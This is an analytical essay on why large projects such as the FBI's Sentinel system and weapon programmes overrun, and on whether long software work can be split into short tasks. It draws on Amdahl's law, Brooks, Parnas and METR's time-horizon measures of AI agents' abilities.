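A closer match comes from the FBI, which twice tried to replace the same obsolete case management system. In 2001 it hired the contractor SAIC to build the first replacement, the Virtual Case File. After the September 11 attacks, the bureau wanted the system sooner and skipped one of the planned stages. SAIC was due to deliver in December 2003, but by January 2005 it had completed only about a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005).

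The Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, which audits the FBI, found in 2005 that the bureau expected to spend $170 million on the system and still had no clear date for finishing it. The office blamed design changes during development, poor early decisions by managers and weak oversight. The FBI abandoned the system that spring.

Its successor, Sentinel, is unrelated to the nuclear missile of the same name. Lockheed Martin began work in 2006 on a plan with four phases, a budget of $425 million and a completion date of December 2009. Nextgov's *Inspector general slams FBI IT program; bureau officials defend it* (2010) reports that the second phase finished only in July 2010, that users complained about the system's performance, and that the FBI ordered Lockheed Martin to stop work. By then the bureau had spent $405 million of a budget that had risen to $451 million, and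 the most difficult development still lay ahead, as The Washington Times (2010) reported.

In September 2010 the FBI took over development of Sentinel with a smaller team and switched to agile methods, in which programmers build software in short stages and show each one to users before starting the next. The whole bureau began using Sentinel in July 2012. In a later survey by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, most respondents reported that it had improved their work.

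| | Plan | Result | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the whole project | $425 million | about $441 million | 4% |
| The same, with running costs the FBI left out | $425 million | about $501 million | 18% |
| Completion of the whole project | December 2009 | July 2012 | 31 months late |
| Duration of the in-house stage | 12 months | 22 months | 83% |

The in-house stage seems to have cost about $36 million, less than a tenth of what the FBI had spent on the first two phases. That is the strongest figure in the case for blaming coordination. The Niskanen Center's *How the FBI blew $1 billion on an efficiency project* credits the recovery to new people and more freedom for in-house staff. Before that, the contractor and the bureau had to satisfy many supervisors. Another Niskanen Center article, *Sentinel or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*, lists 18 bodies in Congress,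 the Justice Department and the FBI that oversaw one or both systems.

However, the comparison is too favorable to the last team, which inherited two finished phases and nine years of lessons about what agents needed. Sentinel also went live without many of the features first promised, and its official cost left out $60 million for operations and maintenance, as InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget* reported. And we know about this team because it succeeded. Agencies often replace a contractor after a disaster, and some replacements fail too.

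Even with one organisation in charge and short stages, the team took nearly twice as long as planned. It had removed much of the friction between the FBI and its contractor, yet it underestimated the work by a larger percentage than Buehler's students underestimated their theses. This overrun may be the most useful fact in the case for forecasting schedules.

### Who changes the weapon

In military projects the customer often changes the plan after work has started. *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (Bolten, Leonard and colleagues, RAND, 2008) sorted the cost growth in 35 major weapon programmes by cause. More than two-thirds of it came from government decisions, such as ordering a different number of weapons or adding requirements. Estimating errors were the second-largest cause.

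The study gives 22% for changes in quantity, 13% for growth in requirements, 9% for changes in schedule and 10% for errors in cost estimates. These figures make sense as percentage points added to the original estimate. If they were shares of the total growth, the three kinds of decision (quantity, requirements and schedule) would add up to 44%, well below two-thirds. A summary, *Why System Costs Go Sky High* (2008), puts technical problems at less than 4%, and financial and miscellaneous causes also contributed less than 4%.

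| Cause | Points added to the original estimate | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in quantity | 22 | about 35% |
| New requirements | 13 | about 21% |
| Changes in schedule | 9 | about 15% |
| Errors in cost estimates | 10 | about 16% |
| Technical problems | under 4 | about 6% |
| Financial and miscellaneous | under 4 | about 6% |

On this reading, total growth was about 60%, and the three kinds of decision accounted for about 71% of that growth, which agrees with the study's summary.

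Buying more missiles costs more money, but it doesn't mean anyone ran the project badly, so changes in quantity should not count as overrun. Without them, cost growth falls to about 40 points. Changes in requirements and schedule account for a little over half of that, errors in cost estimates for about a quarter, and technical problems for about a tenth. The small share from technical problems looks like strong evidence against irreducible difficulty as the explanation.

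This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the categories describe what officials recorded, which often isn't why costs grew. If a new radar doesn't work and the Air Force gives its engineers two more years, the added cost can appear as a schedule decision. If an engine turns out to be harder to build than expected, the added cost can appear as a bad estimate. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers concluded in *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment* (2010) that the Pentagon's measures were no use for finding the root causes of cost growth. So the true share of technical difficulty could be well above a tenth.

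Not every change of requirements is a coordination failure. If a weapon takes 11 years to develop, the enemy may have new defences by the time it is ready, and changing the design could be the right decision. Changes caused by divided authority are clearer failures, as when Congress and the armed services want different things, or when a budget cut stretches out production and leaves a factory half idle.

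The Sentinel nuclear missile shows how the categories overlap. In July 2024 the Department of Defense estimated that it would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the estimate of September 2020. (GAO's 37% increase, given earlier, compares a different pair of estimates, starting from about $94 billion instead of the Department's roughly $78 billion.) Most of the growth came from the launch sites and the work of converting them. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that officials blame the civil engineering, not the missile. The Air Force had planned to reuse the old Minuteman III silos, but found that many were too decayed or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to dig 450 new ones, up to 120 of which may be on land it doesn't yet own.

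Under RAND's categories, this could count as an estimating error, because the first budget assumed the silos were usable, or as a decision, because the Air Force chose to build new ones. A thorough survey of the silos before 2020 might have caught the problem, so better planning could probably have removed much of the overrun. It is less clear that planning would have made the missile cheaper, because the silos would have been just as decayed.

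The Sentinel missile programme also shows plainer signs of poor coordination. In February 2026, more than five years into development, the Air Force still needed to produce an integrated master schedule, a single timetable linking all the parts of a programme, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). The project has to replace more than 600 facilities in five states, and its software was also behind schedule. GAO gave March 2028 as the date of the first flight, about four years late. By September, the programme expected to begin flight tests in 2027, according to Stassis's *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026).

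In 2024, the Pentagon withdrew the Sentinel missile's approval to enter full development. An official said in early December 2026 that a new approval was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). A new cost estimate was due at about the same time, so the overrun will soon be measured against a new baseline.

Size appears to make these troubles worse. Gansler and colleagues found that programmes worth more than $7.95 billion were much more likely to exceed the legal limits on cost growth, and that those below $3.5 billion rarely did. RAND's later *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* compared six programmes with extreme cost growth and four with little. The six were much larger and more complex, and RAND advised splitting such programmes into smaller ones where possible. Ten programmes is a small sample, and large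 weapons also tend to use newer technology, which may explain some of the difference. Splitting helps only if the pieces can work independently. Otherwise, the parts still depend on each other but belong to separate programmes, each with its own budget and contractor.

### Can anyone remove it?

All four comparisons set a bad case beside a better one, so selection may account for some of the gap. Suppose 60 cities organise their subway projects equally well, but geology, exchange rates and accounting make costs vary, so that one city in six pays at least 35% more than the typical city. The most expensive of the 60 would then pay about four times as much as the cheapest. For these factors to produce a tenfold gap, one city in six would have to pay at least 65% more than the typical city, which seems too much for lines in similar cities. The Transit Costs Project also identifies specific things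 that New York paid for and other cities did not, such as 200 metres of station beyond the end of the train.

However, its researchers chose cases because they were expensive or cheap and then asked why, and the people they interviewed may have blamed whatever annoyed them most. Boston's Green Line Extension is a useful check because the site stayed the same while the management changed. The transit agency first ran the project with four to six full-time employees and relied on consultants. Costs grew until that version failed. The agency then hired a manager and built its own team, and the line opened in 2022. But the agency also simplified the stations, so we cannot credit the team with all of the savings.

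The cases make it hard to believe that most of the cost of these projects was inherent in the work, since others built similar subways and reactors for a fraction of the American price. The evidence on time is weaker, because three of the four comparisons measure money, and a subway that costs a tenth as much does not open in a tenth of the time. In the FBI's case, the only comparison with good dates, the final team was 83% late.

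Some organisations may also be unable to avoid a cost that others avoid. New York's premium over London and Paris for building subways goes back to the 1930s. In 1982 Congress passed the Nunn–McCurdy law, which makes the Pentagon report weapons whose unit costs rise too far. Gansler and colleagues found that cost growth stayed high afterwards, and that for more than 20 years programmes escaped the law by adopting a new baseline for measuring that growth. When Congress closed that loophole in 2006, the costs of 40 of the 85 major programmes turned out to have grown enough to breach the law. Anyone forecasting the cost of the next American subway or missile should treat this kind of waste as nearly permanent, even though Milan avoids most of it.

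International comparisons are least useful for measuring waste that every country shares. They measure the gap between the worst organisations and the best, and even the best have large teams, handovers and parts that have to meet. Italian and Turkish cities spend about 10% of construction costs on design and management, and nobody knows how much of that a better organisation could save. If every builder loses two years to the same kind of waiting, the comparison shows no gap, and the two years look like part of the task. The difference between New York and Milan therefore shows roughly how much of the cost good organisations already avoid, but not how long the work would take if coordination took no time.

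## Whether year-long tasks are made of shorter ones

Even with perfect coordination, the time a project takes depends partly on how its work can be divided. If a ten-year project consists of thousands of two-week jobs that people could do at the same time, a large, well-run team could finish it quickly. If each step builds on what people learned in the previous one, extra people would mostly wait.

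In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) suggested that most large software projects are made up of short jobs. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and she was trying to judge how soon AI agents might run such projects alone.

### The conjecture

Cotra argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging between several people, because each action depends on the last. A simple browser game that takes a programmer one day has separate parts, but they affect each other so much that one person could probably write it fastest alone. When an online shop takes a month of work, one programmer can build the checkout while another builds the stock control. Teams nearly always divide projects that take several person-years. Cotra concludes that very few tasks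 are a year long by nature. She compares big software projects to a school maths test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each.

The argument has four premises:

1. Most projects of many person-months consist of tasks that would take one person a few weeks at most.
2. An AI agent can reliably do tasks of that length. Cotra's example is 80 hours, or two working weeks.
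3. Other agents, acting as managers, can divide the project into such tasks, and managing it never takes more than 80 hours at a stretch.
4. The agents keep such good records that none of them needs to have the whole project in mind.

If all four are true, agents could keep making progress on a project of any size. Only the second is about how capable AI is, and the other three are about projects themselves, so the history of human projects is evidence for or against those three.

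Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People do better work when they understand the whole project, and task lists don't capture all of that understanding. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack this context might take two months. That is about 350 hours, more than four times what the agent can manage.

One reply is to divide the planning too. If planning a job always takes a third as long as the job, then planning the two-month plan takes about 115 hours, and planning those 115 hours takes about 39 more. All this planning would add 48% to the work, which might be acceptable because agents cost little to run. But planning may be the hardest part of a project to divide, because the planner has to see how everything fits together.

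Cotra still expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software, partly because agents will write far more plans and notes than human teams have the patience for. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went further and guessed that most tasks would divide into eight-hour pieces.

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published some months before Cotra's post, argues the opposite. Its author, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs, points out that finishing a subtask also gives programmers a better understanding of the problem. They may have found a handy way to test the code or a small reason to doubt the overall approach. Twenty such doubts might justify a change of plan, but if twenty workers had one each and then left, nobody would put them together. Good records would help only if workers wrote down doubts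 that seemed too small to mention.

The author compares two projects. The first version of Google Docs took three people about four months, and they could keep the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a service for analysing computer logs, took roughly 100 person-years. Its engineers had to look at a month of faults and find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. Two examples from one person are thin evidence, and some of Scalyr's difficulty was commercial, because its largest customer left.

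But the Scalyr example shows a problem with describing work by the length of its tasks. An engineer might need only an afternoon to spot the pattern in a month of faults, but only after years of working on that system. When a system is new, nobody with that experience is available to hire, so engineers have to gain it during the project. A project can therefore need years of continuous experience even if no task in it takes more than a few days.

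### Solo time and team time

Cotra credits a colleague, Tom, with the idea that team time might be a better measure of a task's intrinsic difficulty than solo time. Suppose one job consists of ten unrelated 80-hour programs, and another of ten 80-hour steps that each start from the result of the last. Both have a solo time of 800 hours, or 20 weeks. The programs have a team time of two weeks, while the steps take 20 weeks however many people are available.

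METR reports results in something like solo time, the amount of serial human labor that a model can replace. Solo time and team time have been close on METR's test tasks, which take people between a second and about 20 hours, but they can differ greatly on projects that take months. If team time is what limits agents, their progress in solo time could speed up sharply once they reach tasks that are easy to divide.

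Team time is hard to observe because real teams lose time to poor coordination and are rarely as large as would be useful. It also includes waiting, so it can overstate a task's difficulty. A drug trial that has to follow patients for two years has a team time of at least two years, even if the work is routine.

The conjecture also doesn't require a short team time. Some AI forecasters instead ask how long each person would need if an unlimited supply of people could each work on a project for a limited time and then hand it over. For the ten dependent steps, the answer may be only 80 hours, provided each worker can start from the previous worker's written results. Agents that can do 80 hours of work could then finish the job, but they would have to work in sequence.

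A project's longest stint is the longest piece of work that one worker has to do without handing it over, and it limits which projects an agent can do at all. The longest chain, meaning the longest sequence in which each step has to wait for the one before it, limits how soon anyone can finish, and it can be very long even when the stints are short.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the effect of the chain in 1967, for computers with several processors. If workers can share a fraction p of the work, the rest has to happen in sequence, and there are s workers, then

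speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If one person would need ten years to do a job, and 30% of the work has to happen in sequence, that part takes three years regardless of the size of the team. Even if an enormous team did the other seven years' work in a day, the job would go only about 3.3 times faster than with one person.

| Share done in sequence | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Upper limit |
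|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 times faster | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.25% | 9.8 | 80 | 286 | 400 |

In a megaproject, only a tiny share of the work can be in the longest chain of dependent steps. If an organisation spends 4,000 person-years on a project and finishes it in ten years, that chain can be at most ten years long, or 0.25% of the person-time. Even if half of the 4,000 person-years went on coordination, the chain would be at most 0.5% of the rest. Larger projects usually have more work that people can do at the same time, such as extra kilometres of track, without a proportionally longer chain.

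This supports Cotra's view of most of the labour in a megaproject. But it does not mean the project could go much faster, because 0.25% of 4,000 years is still ten years. The true chain might also be much shorter than ten years, but we can't determine its length from the overrun record, which gives only how long projects took.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper on computer systems built around AI models, adds a term for coordination between AI agents. If each agent in a team works at efficiency E, then s agents do the work of s × E perfectly coordinated ones. If 30% of the work must be done in sequence and E is 0.5, a hundred agents would be 3.2 times as fast as one, compared with 3.3 times under perfect coordination. As long as E stays constant, poor coordination means that more agents are needed to get near the same limit. In the earlier example where every pair of people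 talks for 15 minutes a week, efficiency falls as the team grows, and adding people beyond about 80 slows the team down.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had to write 20 small pieces of code. In one version 18 of the pieces were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third 16 depended on each other. Under the law, five agents could be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one on these versions. The speed-ups came in the predicted order, and teams gained almost nothing on the most sequential tasks. On the most independent tasks the speed-up was typically about 2.2, significantly below the limit, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models, did not fall significantly short. The researchers divided the work themselves and knew which pieces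 depended on which, so the experiment did not test whether agents could divide a real project.

### Essential difficulty and where to cut

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) asks which parts of software work could ever get much faster, and separates essential difficulty from accidental difficulty. The essential difficulty is working out the design, which covers the data, the relationships within it and what the program should do with it. The accidental difficulty comes from expressing that design on a particular machine, for example from writing it in an awkward language or waiting for the computer.

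Brooks's arithmetic is the same as Amdahl's. If accidental work is less than nine-tenths of the total, eliminating it will not make programmers ten times as productive. He thought that the big gains of the past, such as better programming languages, had come from removing accidental work, and that less of it remained each time. He also expected little from artificial intelligence, because he believed the hard part of software was deciding what to say. But he was considering the techniques of the 1980s, and today's AI models also help with design, so they can speed up some of the work he considered essential.

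Essential difficulty limits how much work can be eliminated, but it does not determine how long each stint has to be. Two designers can often work on different parts of a design at once if somebody has divided it well. Parnas (1972) explains in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* how much depends on the division.

His example is a program that indexes titles. It lists every rotation of every title in alphabetical order, so "Dams of Norway" also appears as "Norway Dams of". Most programmers would divide the program by its steps, with one module, or separately written part, to read the titles, another to rotate them, another to sort them and another to print the result. The groups writing these modules would have to agree on the layout of the stored tables they all use before starting, and changing how the program stores its titles could mean rewriting every module.

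Parnas instead designed each module to hide one design decision from the others. One module handles storage, and the rest call it to get a particular letter of a particular word. The groups only have to agree on the form of these calls, so they can start working separately sooner, and a change in storage affects only one module. The same program can therefore be easy or hard for several groups to share, depending on how it is divided.

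This helps the conjecture, since a project that seems indivisible may just need a better division. But Parnas's method begins with a list of the difficult decisions and the ones likely to change. For a new kind of project, working out that list could be much of the work, and could easily take Cotra's two months. Parnas's evidence is also modest. He reasoned from a program that one good programmer could write in a week or two, and he noted that many systems then notorious for their problems were already highly modular.

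### Four projects

Cotra's own candidate for a real year-long task is a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. Whether that is a year-long task depends on what happens during the year, and an outside observer could not tell the following three cases apart. In the first, there are 25 possible approaches, each takes two weeks to try, and exactly one works. One mathematician would need about 26 weeks on average, while 25 working in parallel could finish in two weeks. In the second, each failure suggests the next approach, so the attempts have to be made in order. In the third, the mathematician gradually gets a feel for the problem that is hard to write down, so the year is one long stint, and passing the work between 26 people for two weeks each would fail.

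When software's requirements become clear only in use, the work is a long sequence of short stints, each depending on the last. Brooks argued that clients cannot specify a modern program completely until they have tried some versions of it. Suppose a police force needs five versions of a records system, and each takes four weeks to build and six weeks to try out. The project takes 50 weeks. Even if building were instant, it would take 30, because the officers need time to use each version. Brooks recommended starting with a program that runs but does almost nothing, and adding to it gradually. Users can then respond sooner, but trying out each version still takes time.

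A first-of-its-kind reactor is harder to classify. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 for modular construction, in which builders lift large prefabricated sections into place. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares the first eight of these reactors, in the United States and China, with 11 that Chinese companies started from 2019. The two completed American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, ran far over budget and schedule, and the first Chinese ones took almost as long to build. The later Chinese reactors reached construction milestones 48% sooner on average after the first pour of nuclear concrete, and their timing varied less. Most of them were still unfinished in 2025, so the final gap could differ.

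Dividing the reactor into modules did not prevent delays on the first reactors built. Having built it once seems to have helped, because later builders could start with a tested design, experienced suppliers and a list of mistakes to avoid. The first builders could not have got all of this by hiring more people, since some of it came from finding out what went wrong on site. But part of the improvement probably came from better coordination among firms that had already worked together, so the 48% does not measure irreducible difficulty.

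A solar farm is closest to the maths test. If it has 500,000 panels and each takes half an hour to install, installation takes about 125 person-years, which 500 workers could finish in three months. The crews need very little from each other, so one that falls behind does not stop the rest. The longest chain is probably in the paperwork, since getting permits and a grid connection could easily take longer than the installation.

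### Why repeated units overrun least

Solar farms also have the smallest average cost overrun of any type of project in Flyvbjerg's data. In *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), he attributes results like this to repetition and speed. Builders who repeat a unit can experiment on a few, learn from each one and improve the next. His main example is a programme he helped plan in the 1990s to build 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal. Villages chose from a few standard designs according to the slope of the land, and the programme finished years ahead of schedule.

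Repetition also makes forecasting easier. Someone who has built ten of a thousand units knows roughly what the other 990 will cost. Independent errors also largely cancel, so if the cost of each unit varies by 30%, the total for a hundred varies by only 3%. Errors do not cancel when they come from something that affects every unit, such as a rise in the price of panels.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, tried to test the effect of repetition using data on 11,011 projects. They call a building block that is modular from the start, like a solar cell, a "modular native", and they put solar farms, electricity transmission, wind farms and pipelines in this category. These projects had a mean cost overrun of 12%, against 54% for the other 19 types. Overruns above 50% occurred in 8.3% of the modular projects and 18.7% of the others.

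Nobody has an accepted measure of modularity, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues looked at the table of average overruns and classified the four best types as modular. The four types with the lowest overruns would look better than the rest even if modularity had no effect. The labels are also debatable. Pipelines, which make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, cross different ground and different owners' land for their whole length, much as roads do, yet roads, which came fifth with an overrun of 15%, count as "other". IT projects also account for about half of the gap between the two groups. Without them, the average overrun for the "other" types falls from 54% to about 33%.

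Repetition does not always make building cheaper. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard American reactor designs they examined. American builders repeated the reactor, but the site, the regulations and much of the surrounding plant kept changing. Solar panels leave the factory finished, so a crew at a new site does nearly the same job as before. Flyvbjerg's explanation is plausible for solar and wind farms, where almost the whole project repeats, but his test cannot show how much of the difference it explains.

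The conjecture requires tasks to be separate, but the benefits Flyvbjerg describes come from tasks being similar. Brooks argued that software has almost no repetition, because programmers who notice two similar parts turn them into one. A large program might divide into a thousand separate two-week tasks, each of them new. Agents could do these tasks in parallel, but they would learn much less about the other 990 from finishing the first ten than builders would on a solar farm. So the good record of solar farms is not a reason to expect that dividing up a large software project will make it finish on time.

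### A thousand identical workers

Suppose a thousand identical workers, each as good as a skilled engineer, take on a megaproject. They keep perfect records, never leave and have no rival interests. A human organisation would have finished the project in ten years using 4,000 person-years, of which half went on coordination. Suppose also that the longest chain is four years. By Amdahl's formula the thousand workers would need

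4 + (2,000 − 4) / 1,000 ≈ 6 years

Ten thousand workers would need 4.2 years, and no number of them could finish in less than four.

Much of the saving would come from avoiding problems between people and organisations. Nobody would have to train replacements, so most of the delay that Brooks's law describes would disappear. Contractors would not charge extra for risks the client passed to them, and subway builders would not have to bargain with operators over staff rooms. Workers would have no reason to hide bad news from each other.

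Identical workers could also shorten the wait for the slowest part, because those who finished early could join the teams that were behind. In the earlier example, the ten teams took 10 months on average, but the slowest took 13. If the remaining work divided perfectly, all ten parts would be ready after about 10 months.

Even with perfect records, no worker could know everything in them. If each of the thousand workers wrote one page per working day, they would produce 250,000 pages a year. Reading them all at two minutes a page would take more than 8,000 hours, about four working years. Somebody would have to choose what each worker read, and would sometimes leave out a page that worker needed.

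However, identical workers may be bad at finding each other's errors, and in Cooper's model of rework, delays depend heavily on how soon people find errors. Suppose 30 of 100 drawings are wrong. An independent checker who spots 80% of errors would leave six. A checker who tends to miss the same errors as the designer might spot only 30% and leave 21, and other workers would then build on them.

The longest chain would remain. Concrete would still need to cure, engineers would still have to dig to learn about some of the rock, and a regulator would take just as long to approve a design. The client could still change its mind, as the government often did in the weapon programmes that RAND studied.

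Outside events would do less damage because the project would be shorter. In an article from Oxford's Saïd Business School, Flyvbjerg gives the example of a once-a-century pandemic, which has a 10–15% chance of hitting a project that lasts 10–15 years but a 3% chance of hitting one that lasts three. The thousand workers' project would have about a 6% chance of being hit.

The project might still overrun. Honest workers can underestimate the work of building a reactor that nobody has built before, and officials could pick the proposal that looks cheapest or understate its cost to win approval.

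The thousand workers would also need a plan. If dividing a project always took a third as long as doing it, as in Cotra's example, a single planner would need 667 years to plan 2,000 person-years of work. Organisations plan megaprojects in far less time, so either people can split the planning between them or planning takes up a smaller share of the work on larger projects. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of her doubt. But planners often stay with a project for years and come to understand it as a whole, so their success doesn't show that they could work in stints of 80 hours.

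## Task length as a measure of AI ability

Whether AI agents could replace the thousand identical workers depends partly on how long a task one agent can finish. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. The agent itself usually finishes a task several times faster than a person does.

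### How METR calculates a horizon

METR tests agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks it used in early 2026, so it relied on an expert's estimate for each.

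Each AI model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. For any other success rate p,

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those figures imply a success curve with a slope of about 0.6. On that curve, doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%.

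Since the curve has only two parameters, a model's results on very short tasks affect its horizon on long ones. In a technical note, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR counts work as a long task only if it is a coherent unit that can't be trivially split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve one each. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

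The horizon is therefore roughly the longest stretch of work that an agent can manage. A tunnel that takes 4,000 person-years is not a 4,000-year task by this definition. If Cotra's conjecture is right, agents with a horizon far below a year could run such projects.

### The November 2026 update

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can finish, measured by how long the task takes a person. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had been doubling every six to seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is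 now about 3.6 months. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. At the current rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and maths, and poorly when success is vague or takes years to confirm.

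The trend is more certain than any single horizon. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Dropping the tasks that METR has made public cuts the model's estimated horizon from 12 hours to about 7. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate.

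Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether human time tracks difficulty for AI consistently across task lengths. They used METR's results for 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, based on which models had solved it, and compared these estimates with the time the tasks take people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with a modest improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took a much larger one.

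Nguyen and Fithian found that allowing for this flat stretch gave better predictions on tasks they had held back from the analysis. It changed the horizons of older models the most and hardly changed those of the strongest models. When the two plotted the models' abilities directly, without converting them to time, the points almost matched METR's original chart. The chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI is improving even where its units are misleading.

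### How far the data reach

Before the November update, none of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, defines a work-year as 2,000 hours. That is 67 times as long as 30 hours, or about six doublings.

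The new tasks are longer, but their human completion times are estimates. Measuring a year-long task as METR measured its short ones would mean hiring about four engineers to each spend a year on the same job. At $100 an hour, one task would cost $800,000 and 30 would cost $24 million. The results would arrive a year later, and at the current rate time horizons would have grown tenfold by then.

Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". All of METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone for three years. Kwa thinks there is no right answer as to which it means, because no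 task in the suite included a conversation with a person.

He also notes that horizons differ between kinds of work, and that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve reading a computer screen than on software tasks. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire who knows nothing about the project, so even an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

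The data also include too few tasks to measure high reliability. Kwa calculates that estimating the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of mistakes. METR had 228 tasks across all lengths.

### Three predictions for a year of work

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, as GPT-6 Astra roughly does. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, its chance of completing a task of one work-year is

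1 / (1 + (2,000 / 40)^0.6) ≈ 9%

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed a different model in 2025. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The horizon is then a half-life:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t / h)

Under Ord's formula, a model with a half-life of 40 hours has about a one in a quadrillion chance of completing a task that takes a work-year, or 50 half-lives. Gus Hamilton fitted a curve that replaces t/h in the formula, the task length divided by the half-life, with (t/h)^k. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and he found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

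| Length of task | METR's logistic curve (β = 0.6) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 80% | 84% | 93% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 400 hours | 20% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 hours | 9% | 0.07% | 1 in 10^15 |

At four hours the three curves are so close that noisy data can hardly separate them, but at a work-year they differ by a factor of about 100 trillion. METR's own method doesn't give a firm answer either. Fitting a single slope to all models, which METR found predicts new tasks better, gives a slope of about 0.8 and lowers the 9% to 4%.

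Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that got through the first month of a long project would be less likely to fail in the second. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve is not evidence of such a decline.

Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but half the tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 hours. About 25% of a mixed batch fail in the first ten hours, and 17% of the remainder fail in the next ten. The failure rate seems to fall because hard tasks tend to fail earlier. This agent would complete about 52% of 40-hour tasks and 12.5% of year-long ones. That is close to METR's curve, even though the agent's failure rate never changes on any task. Zhao proves that curves like METR's are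 compatible with a constant failure rate or even a rising one.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, we would expect a model's attempts at a task to all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens in 83% of cases in METR's data. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed another third.

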